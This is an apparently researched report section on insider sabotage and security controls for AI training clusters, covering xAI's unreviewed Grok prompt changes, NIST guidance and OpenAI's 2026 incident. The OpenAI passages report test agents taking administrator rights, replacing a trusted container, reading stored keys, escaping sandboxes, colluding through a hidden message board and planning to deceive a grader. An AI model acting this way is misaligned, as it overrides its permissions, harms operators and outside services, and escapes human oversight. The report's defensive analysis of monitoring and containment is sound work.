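Kyoto's accident could happen in almost the same way on a training cluster, which also keeps many people's files on shared disks and runs maintenance scripts with administrator rights. People use finished datasets, older base models and the Python environments that jobs start from every day but seldom change them, so a rule that deleted everything nobody had edited for 11 days would remove them while sparing the newest checkpoints. Jobs would fail at different times as they reached the missing files, so engineers might at first look for a separate cause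 for each failure.

Deleting servers would do less lasting harm to a training run than to a service like Webex Teams, because the run can resume from a checkpoint once the servers are restored. But if Cisco's 456 machines had been training servers with eight GPUs each, two idle weeks would have wasted about 1.2 million GPU-hours, or $2.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A team with spare machines could reduce that cost by moving the run to them.

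The bigger difference is that people noticed the damage in these cases quickly, whereas a corrupted training run can continue for weeks without anyone suspecting sabotage. Employees who cannot log in complain within minutes, and customers notice when a meeting service stops. Even in Kyoto, where the program deleted files few people were using, staff discovered the loss in less than two days.

Late discovery also makes it harder to identify who was responsible, because administrators delete old logs to save space. HPE's script kept its backup logs for about 10 days, which is reasonable for routine maintenance. But Tian's former colleagues say he tampered with LlamaGen in March 2024, and they did not find the scripts in his directory until 31 July. If ByteDance had kept its record of who wrote to shared files for only 10 days, the March entries would have been gone by the second week of April.

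## xAI, 2025: changes to Grok that bypassed review

In February and again in May 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, blamed an employee's unapproved change for strange behaviour by its chatbot, Grok. Both changes affected a live product, not a training run, and did not alter the model's weights. They are still relevant to training because one person could change a system's behaviour without a second person's approval, as people on many research clusters can.

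The changes altered Grok's system prompt, the text xAI puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Editing the prompt or restoring the old text takes minutes, whereas a team that finds a bad change in a training run has to go back to a checkpoint from before the change, if it still has one.

### February: an instruction to ignore sources

Within days of Grok 3's release, a user on X posted screenshots of its instructions. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reported that one line told the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok briefly stopped using such sources in its answers, though press reports don't give the number of hours this lasted.

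Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his explanation that an employee added the line without asking anyone because they thought it would help. Babuschkin also wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed the line once users pointed it out.

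Babuschkin thought the system had worked as it should, because xAI let users see the prompt. Someone outside the company did find the change by choosing to look at the prompt, but only after the change had reached the public. He described the change as a well-meant mistake, which would not be sabotage, but a hostile employee could have used the same access.

### May: "white genocide" and a review process that failed

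In the early hours of 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. This went on for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and by the next day Grok seemed normal again.

xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised modification directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It also admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", in a statement that Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes. The company promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. According to IT-Online, it also undertook to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. The other new measure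 was round-the-clock monitoring, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* mentions in its account of a later failure.

No outsider checked xAI's account. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that the company did not disclose who made the change or how, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that it did not say what happened to the staff involved. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a junior engineer bypassed the rule or someone senior was allowed to ignore it. Grok told users that its prompt instructed it to accept the "white genocide" story as real, but a chatbot can invent such an explanation.

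The extent of the damage is also unclear. That same week, Grok generated text questioning how many Jews the Nazis murdered in the Holocaust. Members of the US Congress later wrote that xAI had blamed this on an unauthorised modification, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported at the time that the company had not clarified whether the two were connected.

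In February, Babuschkin said only that the employee had asked nobody, whereas the May statement referred to an existing review process. xAI may have introduced the process in between, or it may always have had one that people could skip. Either way, by May the company required review but could not reliably enforce it.

### July: a failure without a rogue employee

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed into the Grok account on X. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update had accidentally brought back old instructions. xAI did not attribute the failure to an employee evading review.

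xAI tested the instructions by experiment and blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. In a thread full of hatred, xAI said, these led Grok to join in.

The update was live for 16 hours, so it ended at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI says its staff noticed the answers that morning, so Grok ran with the faulty instructions for at least about three hours after that. If round-the-clock monitoring was in place by then, it did not lead to a quick shutdown.

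Musk's explanation differed from his company's. He wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces the post). xAI said in a statement, copied on the website *Groks instructies*, that the cause was independent of that model. Both could be partly right, because the same instruction can be harmless with one model and harmful with another, and a reviewer who read only the instruction would have difficulty predicting which.

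Users can also make Grok answer strangely without any change by staff. IBTimes UK reported that in August 2026, people put insults about Musk in their X profiles and got Grok to repeat them. Before blaming an insider, investigators therefore need a record of the instructions Grok was running.

### What became of the promises

xAI did publish its prompts. Its xAI page on GitHub has a public collection of them, and in November 2025 Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that the company regularly released the full text. Anthropic also published prompts for its chatbot, while OpenAI, Google and Meta did not.

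Publishing prompts helps only if the published text is the one in use. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison noticed that the line about offending people, which xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour, did not appear in the published history. He recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live, because the company's manual process was clearly inadequate. Renée DiResta had already warned in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that publication might be "transparency theater", and suggested that companies also disclose when they manually adjust a model's behaviour.

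The extra checks are harder to assess. On 21 July, fourteen senators and two representatives asked xAI which ones it had introduced since May (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). The security section of xAI's December 2025 safety framework dealt with theft of information about its models (xAI, 2025). The June 2026 version added insider threats and least privilege but did not mention a second person approving changes (xAI, 2026). A company can require such approval without writing it into a public framework, so the omission doesn't mean that xAI broke its promise.

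### How change review works

Software teams usually keep their code in Git and treat one version, the main branch, as official. Under change review, the server refuses direct edits to that branch. An engineer instead proposes a change, and colleagues see exactly which lines would differ. The server adds the change to the main branch only after someone other than the author approves it. For sensitive files, the team also names the people whose approval counts, so that a change to an optimiser, for example, goes to someone who understands the mathematics.

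An insider can look for a way around the review rule. They might get a harmless change approved and then edit it, so the server should cancel an approval whenever the change is edited. Administrators can often turn the rule off, and a person who controls two accounts could approve their own changes. xAI has not said how the May change got past its review process.

Teams also need an emergency exception to the review rule. If a chatbot starts praising Hitler at 3 a.m., the engineer on duty shouldn't have to wake a colleague before fixing it. The exception can let one person make a change for a limited time, alert others immediately, and record the change in an audit log. A colleague reviews it the next day. If a team uses the exception every week, it has become a way to avoid review. Engineers should be free to restore the last approved version at any time, since a second person has already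 checked it.

Approval covers only the official copy of the code. Someone who can log in to the machine that runs it may be able to edit the copy there, as Tian's former colleagues say he did with PyTorch. A team can guard against this by letting only an automatic system install changes and by regularly comparing a hash of the running version with a hash of the approved one. If the comparison runs every five minutes, an unapproved prompt should trigger an alarm within about that time.

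The team should hash the final text that the model reads, leaving out parts that differ in every conversation, such as the user's post. xAI stores its prompts mainly as templates, which a program fills in before the model reads them. If the July update added the old lines after that step, the approved template could have matched its hash while Grok received a different prompt.

### Why research clusters are harder

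A product like Grok has one official version at a time, while a research cluster runs thousands of experiments. Meta's larger cluster runs about 7,200 jobs a day. If a colleague spent ten minutes checking each one, the reviews would take 1,200 hours a day, or full-time work for 150 people. The real burden would be smaller because many jobs repeat the same code with different settings. But researchers may also rewrite their code every hour and start jobs from personal folders that no server protects.

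A more realistic rule is to review changes to files that other people's jobs depend on, such as shared Python environments, datasets and base models, and let researchers change their own experiments freely. At ByteDance, this rule would have covered the copy of T5 that LlamaGen used, which the colleagues say Tian corrupted. It would not have prevented Tian from stopping a colleague's job, which he admits doing, because that doesn't require changing a shared file.

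Large runs justify a stricter rule. The scheduler could let anyone start a short test on eight GPUs but reject a month-long job on 1,000 unless its code comes from an approved version. Approved code could still load a file from someone's personal folder, and the owner could change that file later. The team can close this gap by copying everything the job needs to read-only storage before it starts. A signed record of what ran would also help reveal changes afterwards.

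### What approval costs

ByteDance's 1,000-GPU job, which had 28 runs in ten days, gives a rough idea of the possible delay. If all 27 restarts had needed approval and the GPUs had sat idle for an hour each time, the job would have lost 27,000 GPU-hours, or about 11% of its computing time. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $54,000.

Engineers could avoid most of this loss by seeking approval while the old run continues, and stopping it only when the new version is ready. The GPUs would sit idle during review only when a run had crashed and needed a fix to continue, and an emergency exception could cover those cases. The reviewers' time is a smaller concern. At half an hour per change, 27 reviews would take less than two working days.

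Requiring approval is a greater burden for small experiments, where a researcher may want to try an idea immediately and the result affects nobody else. It would give people a reason to work around the system, and they might then use the same workaround for changes that do affect others.

### Subtle faults and responsibility

A bigger weakness of change review is that reviewers miss subtle faults. Most people would think it sensible to tell Grok to reply like a human, and xAI had to run experiments to identify the lines responsible for Grok's behaviour. HPE's script at Kyoto University was correct when read from start to finish, so a reviewer would probably have approved it too. An insider can also hide a harmful line in a long, boring change and send it to a busy colleague.

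Even unreliable review makes repeated sabotage riskier. Suppose a reviewer notices only one harmful change in five. An insider who needs a single change has an 80% chance of success, but one who needs five has only a 33% chance of getting them all through, if the reviews are independent. Sending every change to the same trusting friend would improve the insider's odds, so the server should sometimes choose the reviewer.

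Review also makes it easier to establish who was responsible for a harmful change that the reviewer missed. The server records the exact change, its date, and the accounts that proposed and approved it. If a model turns out to be faulty months later, investigators can trace the line to its author. The two sides at ByteDance still disagree about who wrote the code at issue. Many people would probably hesitate to put their name to sabotage, and some code, like the kill switch at Eaton, would be awkward to explain to any colleague. The record does not prove intent, because honest engineers also write bad code.

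Two-person review can weaken responsibility if the author relies on the reviewer to find mistakes and the reviewer trusts the author not to make any. Reviewers also have to be free to reject changes. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming that it had fired him for raising safety concerns and that his efforts to put guardrails on Grok had made him a target (Reuters, *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, 2026). His claims are unproven, but employees who fear retaliation may approve changes they doubt.

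Review records list only the people who used the review process. When someone bypasses it, as xAI says happened in May, investigators have to rely on login records and the history of files on the running machines.

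## OpenAI, 2026: wide internal access, an outage caused by agents, and new controls

OpenAI had two problems with internal access in 2026. People familiar with the company said that employees could see far more code and research than their work required. In late June, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took control of a software service that many research jobs shared, and in early July they overloaded it until it stopped. Both problems show how much a person or program can do with ordinary access, though neither involved sabotage by an employee.

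### What employees could see

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had warned about security for years, in a story The Indian Express carried in early November 2026. Some employees had complained to the company's leaders and board before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

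Their main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones they didn't work on. The repository was so large and complicated that a thief might once have struggled to find anything, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository does not contain model weights. It also said it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can restrict access to its most valuable files and still leave much of the rest open to its employees.

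These complaints are mostly about read access, which matters more for theft than for sabotage. Three of the people made a complaint more relevant to sabotage. They said that employees often modified internal tools, including the isolated environments for testing new models, and that nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems. An employee could therefore have weakened a shared tool by accident or on purpose. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

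Broad access also makes a stolen account more useful to an attacker. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach internal systems, including the main code repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competing AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI's priorities may have changed somewhat over the summer. One of Reuters' sources said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work.

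### An accusation of spying

On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who was an OpenAI engineer at the time. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The allegations are unproven, and they describe spying rather than sabotage, since the reported charge does not concern changes to code, data or models. Alfozan's lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

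DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, report that researchers think AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls would do little about a recorder, because anyone who can enter a meeting room can leave one there. They are more relevant to the AI tool, because a tool that searches all of a company's documents can collect facts that one employee would never have found by hand. Companies can restrict the tool to documents that the user can already open, but this helps only if the user's permissions are narrow.

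### How agents overloaded a shared service

OpenAI tests how well its unreleased models can find and exploit security flaws, so that it knows what safeguards they need. During the tests, each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Agents still have to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing and supplying software packages. Many research jobs shared one copy of Artifactory and one login.

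A package service is a sensitive part of any cluster because jobs get their software from it. Whoever controls it may be able to change what other people's jobs install, even without write access to those people's directories.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the trouble began in May, when agents that were missing a file they needed for a task started leaving notes for one another in the package service. On 26 June, agents in a security test gained administrator rights to the service and used them to run commands on it over the next eight days. Late on 4 July, the volume of their activity made the service unavailable.

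Staff had already seen parts of this. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the notes and also found cases of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged network scanning. On-call staff traced it to the security test and found that agents were using the package service as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. Activity that looks like hacking is presumably easy to dismiss when it comes from a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

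The outage finally led staff to examine the service itself. On 5 July they found an unauthorised user account, unapproved storage areas, added programs that could run commands, and altered settings. They took the service offline, kept its storage as evidence and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. New research jobs no longer received the shared login, and the security tests resumed on 7 July.

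Investigators had learned that agents held administrator rights and which flaw had let them get those rights, but had not understood that agents on separate tests were working together. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered, although on-call staff had found the board a week earlier. The rebuild erased the board, but by 8 July agents had created another and regained access to the internet.

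The shared login probably made the pattern harder to see. When hundreds of agents use one account, the service's log shows a single very busy user. If each test had its own login, the log would show unrelated tests reading one another's files. Researchers who share a project account are harder to investigate for the same reason.

There is no sign that the agents meant to stop the service, which was more useful to them when it worked. In that respect the outage resembles the accident at Kyoto University more than it resembles Tian stopping a colleague's jobs. But the agents obtained administrator rights deliberately, and staff discovered those rights after nine days because the service had failed. Fewer agents might have kept those rights for much longer without causing an outage.

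The account of the outage rests largely on OpenAI's own investigation, and outsiders have checked it less than the events that followed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI commissioned a review from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, but asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

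### What the agents did to OpenAI's own systems

Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for answers to their test tasks broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which distributes AI models. They also attacked OpenAI's research systems, but OpenAI treats that attack as separate activity.

Starting on 9 July, agents replaced a container in the package service's store. The replacement kept the original's trusted name, so a job that requested the original could have run the agents' software instead. OpenAI believes the agents were trying to get one test machine to run this software so that an agent could complete its task. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any job loaded the false container.

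This action by the agents most resembles what Tian's former colleagues allege, because it changed shared software that other jobs relied on. It apparently caused no harm only because no job requested the container in time. A job that requested the container by its hash, not just its name, would have rejected the replacement.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator rights. Agents also gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

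The monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. A faster response could have prevented three actions that OpenAI's timeline places between those times: agents read the stored keys at 14:43, took over the underlying machine at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that had carried messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also began to rebuild the whole cluster. Rebuilding is expensive, but after an intruder has had full control of a machine, its owner can't safely assume that a search will find every change.

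OpenAI says the incident did not affect customers' data or its products, and its report describes no damage to a model's weights or training data. The incident mainly delayed training. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

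### Restricting networks and confining code

In the plan for its research systems, OpenAI assumes that agents may take over any single job, service or machine, and tries to keep the damage from spreading. Under the plan, research jobs can connect only to approved destinations, and firewalls outside a job's control enforce the limit. By 18 August, OpenAI said it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account keeps even when no task needs them.

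Despite these measures, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet in September, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents now use a stored collection of web pages instead.

The plan also requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network limits around each machine and another around the cluster. If agents get past the first set, the second should still contain them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes both kinds of isolation as part of the company's current system.

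### Testing the defences

OpenAI has its own models attack these barriers continuously. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what the models had found by late October, including ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and a way to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that let agents escape from virtual machines, and that its monitoring now checks for attempts by agents to collaborate.

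OpenAI also uses models to search its systems for excessive permissions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). This could help against human insiders too, because few administrators have time to look for every permission an engineer kept after a repair.

### Monitoring and response

Other AI models monitor the agents' written reasoning and the commands they run. When this system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts safety, security and research staff. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If staff had followed this rule for the alert on 19 July, they would have stopped the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored keys.

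OpenAI estimates that monitoring agents adds roughly 20% to the computing they use. At that rate, monitoring a million GPU-hours of agents' work takes another 200,000 GPU-hours, which cost $400,000 at $2 each.

The company also replayed records of the July events through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the original break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had studied these events while improving its monitoring, which made the replay an easier test. The September escape is better evidence, because the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

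For incident response, OpenAI promised severity levels, clear rules about which teams must act, and designated staff with authority to stop or restart a run. These measures address the failures of May and June, when staff saw the problem but did not pass it on or stop the test.

The table separates the measures that OpenAI has described as operating from those it described as planned or unfinished. The last column gives the date of each description, so some of the planned or unfinished measures may now be operating.

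| Area | In place by December 2026, by OpenAI's account | Planned or unfinished when described |
|---|---|---|
| Network and access | No live internet in frontier training; fewer shared services and standing privileges | Transfer of all paused research jobs to the new controls (August) |
| Confined execution | Sandboxes and virtual machines for frontier training | Isolation or replacement of all remaining support services (August) |
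| Security testing | Continuous attacks by OpenAI's own models | A joint exercise with the security firm Cathedral (November) |
| Monitoring and alerting | Monitoring of frontier reinforcement learning, tests and internal tool use | More sensors on individual machines; decoys that reveal an intruder (August) |
| Incident response | Alerts to staff around the clock; the 30-minute rule | Severity levels; a company-wide tool for halting tests; automatic shutdown (August) |

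OpenAI was still planning the exercise with Cathedral when it announced it on 2 November. In September it also recommended keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, where nobody can edit them, and pausing a run automatically after a serious alert. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* presents both as proposed practices, so it is not evidence that OpenAI had adopted either.

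Independent confirmation is limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in a separate pilot review. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

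The plan is also designed mainly to control agents. Cutting a cluster off from the internet makes it harder to steal a model, but an engineer with access to the cluster can still alter an optimiser. The published plan does not require a second person to approve changes to training code or data, though OpenAI may have such a rule elsewhere. The measures in the plan would not by themselves stop a trusted employee from doing what Tian's former colleagues allege.

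### Is an agent like a human insider?

Like an employee, an agent with a working login has authorized access to the system. But it has no grievance against a colleague and no employment contract to break. The agents in July were trying to complete test tasks, some of which may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

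Managers should look for different warning signs in agents than in human insiders. Davis Lu began sabotaging Eaton's systems after a reorganisation reduced his role, and a supervisor might have noticed his resentment. With agents, a better warning sign is a task they cannot finish. OpenAI is now training its models to report such tasks or stop safely, and it can also remove broken tasks before a run begins.

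Punishments like the prison terms Ramesh and Lu received might deter a person, but they do not deter an agent, which has no liberty or career to lose. The people who chose the agent's task and permissions remain responsible for what it does.

The scale is also different. The ByteDance, Cisco and Eaton cases each involved one person accused of acting alone. METR counted about 1,200 agents that communicated, more than 70,000 notes and messages, and some 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Human procedures are too slow for activity on this scale. The agents on 19 July gained control of a cluster within hours, so a next-day review by a colleague, which may be reasonable for an engineer's emergency change, would have come too late.

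Copies also complicate the rule that a second person must approve a change, which works because two employees are unlikely to want the same sabotage. Two copies of a model have had the same training and may make the same bad decision. Approval by a person, or perhaps by a differently trained model, would be more independent. But copies don't always behave alike. Some agents that found the message board refused to take part because they judged the activity unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI's accounts do not describe any agent warning staff.

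AI agents differ from human insiders most clearly in how closely an employer can confine and monitor them. OpenAI can keep an agent in a sealed environment and record every command, which no company could reasonably do to its staff. The agents also wrote out much of their reasoning, including plans to deceive the automated grader, which gave investigators evidence of their purpose. An agent may leave things out of its written reasoning, but in the ByteDance dispute, Tian's former colleagues had to infer his intent from scripts and login records alone.

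OpenAI could also withdraw the whole model at once, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It could repeat the experiment under different conditions, which an employer cannot do with an employee's past conduct. When OpenAI used the instructions and software of its ordinary ChatGPT product, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests.

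The July figures are a poor guide to everyday use because, in those tests, OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit software and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. But problems also occur in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused employees' access to a long-running model after it took unwanted actions, then restored limited access with more monitoring.

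When employees use agents for their own work, human and AI insiders can become hard to tell apart. Tian says that he had ChatGPT write the program that stopped a colleague's jobs, but that he ran it himself. An agent could now both write such a program and run it under an employee's account, and the log would show the employee's name whether or not the employee had asked for the program. Giving each agent its own account, linked to the person who started it, would at least show whether the agent or the person issued the command. Investigators would still need the person's instructions to the agent to work out who intended the damage.

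## Controls proposed by NIST and RAND, and what developers have adopted

Operators of shared clusters can draw on two main sets of public guidance. NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes security advice for supercomputers, including those that train AI models. RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale of five security levels for AI companies in 2024. NIST's advice addresses the whole cluster but covers insiders only briefly. RAND takes insiders more seriously but wrote only about the theft of models. A company worried about sabotage therefore has to combine the two and fill some gaps itself.

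### NIST's four zones

*High-Performance Computing Security* (NIST SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a cluster into four zones and lists the threats to each. NIST describes it as a conceptual guide, so it has no compliance checklist.

| Zone | What it contains | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login machines, web portals, file-transfer servers | Password guessing, harmful downloads, users who can see one another's commands and jobs |
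| Management | Scheduler, user accounts, system settings, logs | Someone gains administrator rights, or takes over a program that acts on users' behalf |
| Computing | The GPU servers | Leaks between users of one server, faulty programs, jobs that use up resources |
| Storage | Shared file systems | Deleted or corrupted files, false data, failed disks, missing backups |

Often only file permissions and the operating system's own checks separate one user from another. On some clusters, anyone who becomes administrator ("root") on one GPU server effectively becomes administrator on every machine, because the others trust that server. If Tian's scripts used administrator rights, as his former colleagues allege, ordinary file permissions might have protected very little.

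Guo and colleagues recommend separate physical networks, including one that only administrators can use. They also recommend cleaning each GPU server between jobs, which can mean restarting it, clearing the GPUs' memory and checking that nobody has changed critical files. Such a check would probably catch an altered copy of PyTorch in the server's own system software, but it could miss one in a container or a user's directory. The guide warns that some auditing tools cannot inspect the inside of containers. According to the anonymous web page about Tian, the changes at ByteDance were inside containers.

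The guide covers insiders in one short paragraph, which distinguishes accidents from malice and mentions that a malicious insider might upload harmful code. It says more about accidents, noting for example that operators often leave user data without backups and that making data read-only protects it from accidental deletion.

### The overlay: accounts, logs and storage

NIST followed the guide with SP 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), an "overlay" that adapts 60 controls from NIST's general catalogue of security controls to clusters. The final version came out on 4 May 2026, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*.

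The public draft had the same number of adapted controls, 60 out of 288 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*). All but one of the 288 came from NIST's moderate baseline, a standard set for systems where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm. The other control limits how many sessions a user can have open at once. The 228 controls that NIST left unadapted still apply, including removing access when someone leaves.

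In NIST's draft, a person's role determines which zones they can enter. Only administrators can log in to management and storage machines. Users can log in to a GPU server only if the scheduler has assigned it to them, and they lose access when their job ends. At ByteDance, the altered machine's records showed logins by its owner and Tian. Under NIST's rule, Tian could not have logged in unless he had a job running on it.

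Administrators also need a separate ordinary account for their own research, so that their experiments never run with root rights. Everyone has to confirm their identity with a second factor, such as a phone or security key, when they enter the cluster and again if they switch accounts. After that they can move between machines without confirming their identity again, which matters for jobs that run for weeks.

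The draft's advice on logging is less suited to detecting sabotage. It gives logs from the management zone the highest priority, followed by the access zone, with storage and computing last. This order is reasonable if the main worry is an intruder trying to take control, and it limits duplicate records when thousands of servers do the same thing. But storage logs would show who wrote to LlamaGen's copy of T5, and computing logs would show who killed a process. An operator can follow NIST's order in general and make an exception for these few events.

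Guo and colleagues recommend collecting logs centrally and caution operators against saving space by recording fewer administrator actions. They also note that some GPU servers have no disks, so if the central log service fails, those servers have nowhere to keep their records.

Users can open files on shared storage from the machines they work on but cannot log in to the storage servers, which also prevents ordinary users from editing records that those servers keep. The draft limits integrity checks to system software and excludes programs that users install and data that they manage, because regularly checking a whole file system would take too long. A server hashing one gigabyte per second would need almost 12 days for a petabyte but only 44 seconds for the 44-gigabyte version of T5, so an operator could reasonably extend the checks to the few shared files that many jobs depend on.

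The draft takes a similar approach to backups. Because operators cannot copy everything, it gives priority to system settings and critical project data, and it says users should promptly move their results elsewhere. A project would have to request that its base models and datasets be treated as critical.

NIST's full catalogue includes a control requiring two people to approve a sensitive action, but the moderate baseline omits it and the draft does not add it. NIST is also preparing separate overlays for AI systems. In a January 2026 outline, NIST (2026) assumes that organisations using these overlays already have the moderate baseline, so the overlays would add to its protections.

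### A design for one cluster

Suppose 40 researchers share 100 servers with eight GPUs each, some working on an image model and the others on a video model. The following design starts from NIST's rules and adds stricter ones where the cases at ByteDance, OpenAI and Kyoto University suggest they are needed.

| Control | Harm it prevents | Work it slows |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts for each project | Members of one project altering another's files | Borrowing a colleague's environment; moving between projects |
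| Jobs confined to their own machines and files | Stopping or editing another team's running job | Small jobs; helping a colleague to debug |
| Read-only shared software and data | Corruption of files that many jobs load | Quick fixes to a library or dataset |
| Write access that expires | Misuse of permissions left over from an old task | Long repairs, which need renewals |
| Two people for administrator actions | One administrator damaging the cluster alone | Maintenance and urgent repairs |
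| Audit logs sent off the machine at once | Erasing the evidence | Jobs that write many small files |

Linux gives each file an owner and a group, with separate permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. In this design each project has its own group, and nobody outside it can write to the project's files. A researcher who works on both projects has a separate login for each and shares neither with anyone else. The group has to match the project, not the whole department. According to the former colleagues, members of Tian's group could all edit one another's directories.

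To confine a job, the scheduler gives it whole servers, and its container can open only the project's own files and the read-only shared ones. Only the job's owner can log in, though the owner can invite a colleague to help with debugging until the job ends. Giving each small job its own server would be wasteful. Two hundred one-GPU jobs would need 200 servers, twice as many as the cluster has, but only 25 if the scheduler puts eight jobs from the same project on each server.

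This would have made it much harder for Tian to stop another intern's jobs, as he admits doing, if the two had worked on different projects. It would not help if he had administrator rights or the intern's password. It also would not protect the scheduler, which can stop any job, so ordinary accounts must not be able to change the scheduler's settings.

Only a special release account can write to shared software and data, and an automatic system uses that account after a change has been reviewed. Each release goes into a new directory, so a running job keeps the version it started with. The storage servers should refuse all other writes themselves. Guo and colleagues note that on most clusters the machine using a file system enforces its permissions, and someone with root rights on that machine could get around them.

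An engineer who needs to edit PyTorch can make a private copy of a few gigabytes, but copying a 63-terabyte dataset like Apertus's for every experiment would be impractical. A researcher who finds bad documents in such a dataset could instead write a short list of the ones to skip, and the training program could apply the list as it reads the data.

Expiring access removes permissions that people forget to revoke. If an engineer needs to write to a directory for four hours but keeps the permission for a year, the directory is exposed for about 2,200 times as long as necessary. The time limit should apply to the engineer's access and not to the training job's, because otherwise a month-long run might become unable to save its checkpoints. Any changes the engineer makes while the permission lasts should also be logged.

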